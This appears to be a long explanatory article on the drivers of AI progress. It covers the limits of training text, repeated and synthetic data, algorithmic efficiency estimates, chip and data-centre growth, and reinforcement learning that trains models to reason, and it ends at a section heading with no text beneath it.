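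The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock of public text in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032. The date moves a year closer if developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, as Meta did with Llama 3. Private messages and closed social media could add about two quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy and, with growth this fast, would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

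### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what repetition is worth by training more than 400 models. One with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss ended only 0.5% higher than that of a model that had read 178 billion different tokens once. Their fitted formula is

effective tokens = *U* × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))]

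where *U* is the number of unique tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass.

| Passes over the text | Value, in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but after about sixteen passes, more repetition helps little. The formula underestimates the harm of heavy repetition, since in some runs with many passes the loss went back up. Those models were overfitting, which means they memorised their training text at the expense of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

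Later experiments showed that the limit depends a lot on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the data at 200 million tokens and did not limit compute. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then raised weight decay to 30 times its usual strength. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step, which discourages memorising. With this change, larger models did better again, approaching a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models did better still (3.27), and combining the two methods achieved a loss that the standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much data to reach.

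A rival proposal was to change the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens, and found that diffusion models learned more from repeated text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the result at the usual weight decay, with losses of 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 3.42 to diffusion's 3.48, so most of diffusion's advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model. Hiding some of the input helped an ordinary model about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

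All these tests are much smaller than a frontier run, and one obstacle appears only at scale. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the number of useful passes through the data from 8 to 20 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But smaller batches require more steps, which have to happen one after another. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need over 20 years of training to get the full benefit. Even if the fivefold gain that Kim and colleagues found carries over to frontier runs, it would postpone when text runs out by about two years at the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues assumed.

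### Text written by models

Models can also write training text themselves. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year. The risk is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. If each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output, the text they produce becomes more uniform and less realistic.

When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare words, facts and styles disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a million words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million words. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, the next model can't learn the word, and neither can any model after it.

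But the example depends on throwing the human text away, which developers have no reason to do. If they keep it, every generation can learn the rare word from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing real and synthetic text, or making the synthetic text more diverse, reduced the problem. Filtering helps further where a program can check the output. A proof checker that rejects bad proofs adds information that the model lacked, and AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems, was trained entirely on synthetic data. Collapse is therefore largely avoidable, but it is less clear whether a model learns as much from a synthetic essay as from a new human one, because no program can check an essay as it checks a proof.

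### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In late 2024, the press reported that AI companies were disappointed with their largest training runs. That December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS conference that the field had reached "peak data" and that pretraining as people knew it would end. By January 2025, Caputo was warning lawmakers in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that the approach their rules assumed "may be hitting a wall".

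Text hadn't run out by 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Their median estimate implied that the usable part of the indexed web held at least three times the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3, before any repetition. Still, new data was getting harder to find, and the next big release, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, seemed to confirm the worry. OpenAI had aimed for another tenfold increase in compute, which it had to spread over several clusters of chips. According to *GPT 4.5*, the model cost 15 times as much as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, for input and 10 times as much for output. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

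People who said that scaling had stopped working could mean that extra compute now improved models less than the scaling laws predicted, that the laws held but the next step was too expensive, or that developers had found a cheaper way to improve models. More chips wouldn't help in the first case, while the other two would only delay the next large training run.

The evidence that returns to pretraining had fallen is weak. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models of different sizes to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. This assumes that GPT-4.5 was trained with ten times GPT-4's compute and that Meta's models are a fair guide to OpenAI's, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that more pretraining had stopped improving models.

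The scaling laws predicted only small gains from more computation. By the original Chinchilla formula, going from 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁶ operations lowers the loss from 1.81 to 1.78, at ten times the cost. There were also too few chips. To continue the pattern of earlier GPT releases, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations. By one estimate, this would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

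Meanwhile, reinforcement learning that trains models to reason before they answer had emerged as a much cheaper way to improve performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with rough figures. Where a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, the new methods gave the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied them to GPT-4.5, but experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and competitors were catching up. It therefore used the methods on a smaller model and released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose that year, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion.

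Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, go further and say that OpenAI built its early reasoning models, o1 and o3, and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* notes that OpenAI keeps this lineage secret. Lorica's figures in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) are consistent with the claim, since GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI struggled with pretraining while Google, Anthropic and xAI gained a lot from scaling theirs. Some of what looked like a general limit on scaling pretraining in late 2024 was therefore an engineering problem at OpenAI.

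### The 2026 models

In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Much better evidence came two months later, when Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because code is more predictable than web text.

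*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The probability that a model assigns to the right token therefore rose by an average of 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

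So pretraining progress resumed, but that doesn't show how much pretraining compute grew. The chart plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would have preferred a plot against training compute, which is needed to compare the results with a scaling law. Better methods could explain much of the drop in loss. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers compute efficiency a very large part of the recent acceleration. The start-up Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute.

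The forum user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and ran several larger training runs on chips it had bought in the meantime. For comparison, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and loss falls over time there too. But pooled benchmark scores show no break to match OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

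Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. At the 2026 rate of improvement, a developer would lower its loss from 0.76 to that range in five or six months. If gw is right, though, much of that rate was a one-time gain from OpenAI catching up on a two-year backlog.

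## 2023 to 2026: how much came from more computing and how much from better methods

OpenAI's published loss curve has dates on it and no compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Researchers have tried to separate the two for the field as a whole, using a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of methods

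Efficiency here is relative to an older method. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and the methods of 2020 would have needed three times as many to reach the same performance, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations by 2020 standards. Anything that improves a model without adding operations counts toward efficiency, including cleaner training text and new network designs.

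### Halving every eight months

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For about 231 of them they knew the loss, the date, and the number of parameters and training tokens. The losses came from Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, test texts that researchers had used throughout the period. Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each token becomes more valuable at a steady rate as methods improve:

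*L* = *A*/(*N*e^(*gt*))^α + *B*/(*D*e^(*ht*))^β

where *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly growth rates for parameters and data. (They left out the unavoidable loss *E*, which their data couldn't determine.) If *g* were 0.5, a billion parameters in 2020 would do the work of 2.7 billion in 2018. Compute is about 6*ND*, so effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h*. After trying some 90 variants of the formula on models left out of the fit, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

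Doubling every eight months means that efficiency rose about 2.8 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Physical compute grew faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and other estimates run up to about 5. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew roughly 11 to 14 times a year, and physical compute accounts for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. That is an average for the period studied.

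The regression assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, which is false. If the companies with the most chips also have the best researchers, the regression can't separate the effects of the two. Ho has since conceded that the resulting error could be large in either direction, and Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for it might cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

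### The same invention saves more at larger scale

A regression on dates gives a rate of progress but doesn't identify the inventions behind it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed one improvement at a time, such as a better optimiser or a better way of encoding word order, from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

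The savings in computing also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs (the standard recurrent networks before 2017) with transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold combined saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold saving implied by Ho and colleagues' rate over the same period.

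Most of the missing factor may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving changes with scale whenever two designs have different scaling exponents. For example, if the old design's reducible loss falls as *C*^−0.06 and the new one's as *C*^−0.08, the new design needs compute proportional to *C*^0.75 to match the old one at compute *C*, so the saving grows as *C*^0.25. Every 10,000-fold increase in compute then makes the saving ten times as large, even if nobody invents anything new.

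Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the compute of a typical notable model in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **All together** | **about 3,360 times** | **100%** |

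This comes to 2.1 times a year. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data, many small inventions left out of the tests, or errors in the exponents.

There is a serious chance that the exponents are wrong. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a line by about five orders of magnitude, and a slightly different slope would change it a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that someone who spent years tuning large LSTMs, as people have done for transformers, might narrow the gap.

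If they are right, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. They imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress relative to ordinary transformers is zero.

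### Higher estimates for recent years

Estimates that cover recent years and some post-training are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of ability. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviewed the literature and made a best guess of tenfold a year for all training.

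| Estimate | Period | Post-training | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Left out | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Left out | 2.1 times |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 2023–2025 | Included | 16 to 60 times |
| Epoch AI | Recent years | Included | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The recent figures come from few data points, and comparing a single pair of models can give an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to 244 million times a year. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, gives a more reliable estimate. The two used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far higher on MMLU, which implies an efficiency gain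 of 2 to 5 times a year.

Ho was also uneasy about the estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Both are transformers, and the differences in their design don't look big enough to explain a gain that large. Scale could explain part of it, and data much of the rest.

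### Better data

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any improvement that more compute doesn't explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that the name is misleading because most of that improvement comes from better training data. Early models learned from barely filtered web pages. Later developers filtered the text, generated more of it with other models, and targeted it at the tasks they cared about. Millidge guesses that Meta's older Llama 2 would still beat Alibaba's Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no one tests for that. Spending on data is also indirect evidence. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and as far as Millidge could tell, most of it came from big AI developers.

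Training on another model's output, called distillation, can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation helps developers who are catching up more than it helps the leader, who has no stronger model to distill. This may be one reason the catch-up estimates are so high.

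*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han, tested the claim directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations each. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well short of the 44 that the two separate savings would give if they multiplied.

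The result may not carry over to large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot when developers remove bad text, while a large one can learn from the good text even when the bad is left in. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and a large model would have to train on it many times. Patel and Han add that many changes to model design keep training stable on huge clusters and were never meant to save operations. These changes let developers use more compute, a benefit that an experiment with 10¹⁹ operations can't detect.

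Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only up to a point. If data did supply most of the gains, the shortage of text threatens progress in methods as well as the size of training runs.

### Falling prices

Falling prices reflect better methods, but also cheaper chips, smaller models and competition. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall by 66% a quarter when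 a score has just been reached for the first time, and by 32% a quarter after two years.

Buyers have saved much less than that. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices. Each year, the price of a token from the same model fell by about 10%, and the price of a token at constant quality roughly halved. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. These results are compatible with those of Roodman and Bye, who followed the cheapest model that could reach an old score, while many customers move to newer models that write more before they answer. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but changed the estimated yearly price fall, 0.73 on a logarithmic scale, by 0.49.

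### Why compute and ideas are hard to separate

Multiplying compute by efficiency treats them as independent, but they rose together throughout the period. Efficiency may have improved because researchers had new ideas every year, or because old ideas worked better in larger training runs. A regression on past models can hardly distinguish these explanations. If compute stopped growing, efficiency would keep rising by 2.8 times a year under the first explanation, but most of that gain would stop under the second. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale add up to only about 9% a year, excluding data.

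Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data, including better tasks for reinforcement learning, is a more likely cause of that improvement than scale.

Finding a good idea also takes compute, because small-scale tests can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, learning from human ratings and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but both became very important at the scale of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A laboratory with few chips could have tried either method and dropped it. For the same reason, AI systems that propose research ideas would still need chips to test them.

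Better experiments could reduce the uncertainty about the past. Someone could repeat the LSTM comparison with a thousand times the compute, or hold a research team's chips fixed and measure how fast its methods improve. But even a precise answer would be an average over past inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single invention supplied 72% of the total. An average dominated by one invention is a poor guide to when the next such invention will come or how large its effect will be. A researcher in 2016 could have measured the progress of recurrent networks perfectly and still been unable to predict the transformer.

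### Can the supply of chips keep up?

Growth in physical compute is easier to measure. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.3 a year since 2010. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, though about half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the compute used in OpenAI's largest runs grew 47-fold in three and a half years. That is a factor of about 3 a year, slower than the long-run trend.

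The supply of chips is growing more slowly still. In October 2026, Josh You and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, arrive in volume.

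The total stock of computing power grew faster than sales, by about 3.3 times a year from 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The 2023 surge explains the difference. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock must slow to about the same rate, which seems to be happening. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest yearly growth in raw computing power at 2.6 times.

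Li's larger figure, 4.6 times, is for the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A model that writes one token at a time has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, so its speed often depends on memory and on the links between chips. Newer chips have improved more in those respects than in arithmetic. Li also estimated, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, that the chips manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once, or almost 2 billion of a cheaper one. Working without breaks, the frontier agents would supply as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, though this comparison doesn't account for the quality of the work.

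A company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled each year. At those rates, a company's share doubles in less than two and a half years. The leading developers can keep this up for a while because most AI chips still belong to other users, but eventually their growth has to slow to the industry's rate. Longer training runs would help only a little, since a run that lasts for years would end with outdated methods.

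### Data centres, power and money

The largest data centres can already support bigger training runs than any known so far. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceX's data centre of that name has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, the Nvidia chip researchers use as a unit. If each H100 equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the whole site could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training in about 18 days, or complete a run ten times as large in six months. Several companies share the site, so no single developer could use all of it for one run.

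Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the power available to computing equipment at the three largest sites in November:

| Data centre | Power |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 946 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 megawatts |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power draw at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing power has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more computing per watt. If power draw keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site would draw around 6 gigawatts by the end of 2028, compared with San Diego's average of about 0.8 gigawatts.

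Data centre developers are increasingly building their own power stations instead of relying on the grid. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group that studies data centres' emissions, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for this purpose. AI worldwide draws only tens of gigawatts, so building even a fraction of these plants would add a lot of power. But they would take time to build, and some may never be built.

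Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that chip production in 2025 was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and the processor into one unit, rather than by the supply of processors. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers must therefore choose between serving customers and training the next model.

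Epoch AI concluded in August 2026, from a study of Anthropic's plans, that money had not been the immediate obstacle to adding more computing. In June, however, it had projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure had already doubled as a share of the US economy, to 1.4%. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. Two more years at Anthropic's rate would take its annual bill from $40 billion to $640 billion, so investors would soon have to expect more revenue from AI than any company has yet earned from it.

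## Late 2024 to 2026: training models to reason by trial and error

Language models had long done better on hard questions when they wrote out their steps first, but they had learned to do this mostly by imitating human text. In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that had also learned by trial and error. During training, it attempted problems with known answers, and the training program made it more likely to reason in ways that had led to correct answers. Kourabi and Patel attribute all of OpenAI's gains over an 18-month period to post-training, which included more and more of this trial and error.

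### Learning from its own attempts

The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides what counts as success. OpenAI kept its recipe secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A training step for its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, went like this:

1. The training program picks 32 problems in mathematics, coding or logic.
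2. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, with the reasoning first and the answer after it. It draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the solutions differ.
3. A program checks each final answer, by comparing it with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and there is a separate reward for keeping to the required format.
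4. The training program compares each solution with the others for the same problem. It then adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in better-than-average solutions become more probable and those in the rest less probable.

The comparison uses a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right solution then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

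An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's rule uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute. Two other terms in the full formula keep the updates small. One limits the gain from a large change in a solution's probability, and the other penalises the model for differing too much from a recent copy of itself.

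Training reinforces every token in a correct solution equally, including any mistakes, because the individual steps aren't graded. The method relies on bad steps appearing more often in failed solutions than in successful ones.

### The results that changed minds

On the 2024 papers of AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematicians in America, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% at the first attempt, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). o1 was also the first model to beat experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond's science questions. In OpenAI's charts, accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and, separately, with the time the model spent thinking. This gave developers two new things to scale when the press was reporting disappointment with pretraining.

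Some early results gave reasons for doubt. ARC Prize, the organisation behind a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, found that o1 got only modest scores on them and asked why its gains elsewhere were so much larger. OpenAI's own raters didn't prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks. OpenAI's later reasoning models did much better on the puzzles when they used more tokens, so o1's scores didn't mark a fixed limit for this kind of model.

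DeepSeek's R1-Zero showed that the method could work on a pretrained model with no instruction tuning and no human examples of reasoning. In 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without any instruction to write more. It also increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often.

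Pretraining also helped the model learn these habits. Guo and colleagues point out that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code and, by accident, web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

R1-Zero was also awkward to use, because it mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning and wrote poorly. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more instruction tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning that included ratings of helpfulness. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, because practice on problems with checkable answers had already produced nearly all of the model's mathematical skill.

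R1-Zero's reinforcement learning also took little compute, about 100,000 GPU-hours or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that Ho and Berg later compared reasoning models with their predecessors and found that on some benchmarks the improvement was as big as the one from the transformer.

### Spending compute on the answer

Thinking time is inference compute, and there are three main ways to use more of it.

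The simplest way is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation per token, so a problem that needs more has to be spread over many tokens, with the intermediate results written down. (Researchers have also tried reasoning that isn't written in words.) Before reinforcement learning, extra length helped little because models seldom detected their mistakes. A model that can go back and correct itself benefits more from a long chain.

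Another way is to make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 5% and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But only two or three of the 50 answers are likely to be right. If a proof checker or a set of software tests can pick those out, the user gets a right answer about 92% of the time. If nothing can, a user who takes one of the 50 at random is right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

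The formula also overestimates how many problems the model will solve when some are harder than others. If the model solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them.

OpenAI reported what selection was worth on AIME:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
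| o1, most common answer of 64 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 according to a trained scorer | 93% |

At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 with extra training could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points by using tests and a trained scorer to choose which of its programs to submit. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model was already writing good enough programs, but the selection method failed to pick them out.

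Search, the third way, divides a problem into steps. A program scores several possible next steps, continues from the most promising and drops the others, much as chess and Go programs do. This avoids wasting a whole attempt on an early mistake, but it requires judging unfinished work, which is usually harder than checking an answer. A model does a little of this within a single long chain of reasoning when it abandons one approach and tries another. R1 also adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem, although Guo and colleagues still saw it reason for longer than necessary on easy questions.

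### A scaling law for practice

Developers could predict pretraining loss before a run, but had no such guide for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and they measured the share of solutions that were right on 1,000 problems held back from training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

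*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the success rate after training with compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches, *M* is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 2, about the value for the paper's best recipe, a run needs nine times as much compute to reach 90% of its total gain as to reach 10%. With *B* = 1.77, it needs twelve times as much.

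They called the recipe ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the run closely followed the prediction. They also compared many design choices and separated those that change *A* from those that mostly change how fast a run approaches it.

| Raised the ceiling | Mainly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| A better loss formula | How training averages the loss over tokens and solutions |
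| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | How it rescales the advantages |
| Longer solutions | Which problems it repeats, and when |
| Larger batches of problems | How far writing solutions and updating parameters overlap |
| A larger model | |

To save time, some chips generate solutions while others update the parameters, and the two groups calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The loss formula uses the ratio of those probabilities, so tiny errors distort training. Calculating the last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, which is one reason pretraining still matters.

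Methods that look better in a short training run can level off at a lower performance in a long one. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but improved the final result, so a developer who compared methods after only a day of training would choose the wrong one.

The division in the table is only approximate. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed, even for the loss formula and the precision. The components partly compensate for one another. The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general.

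### Does practice create ability or draw it out?

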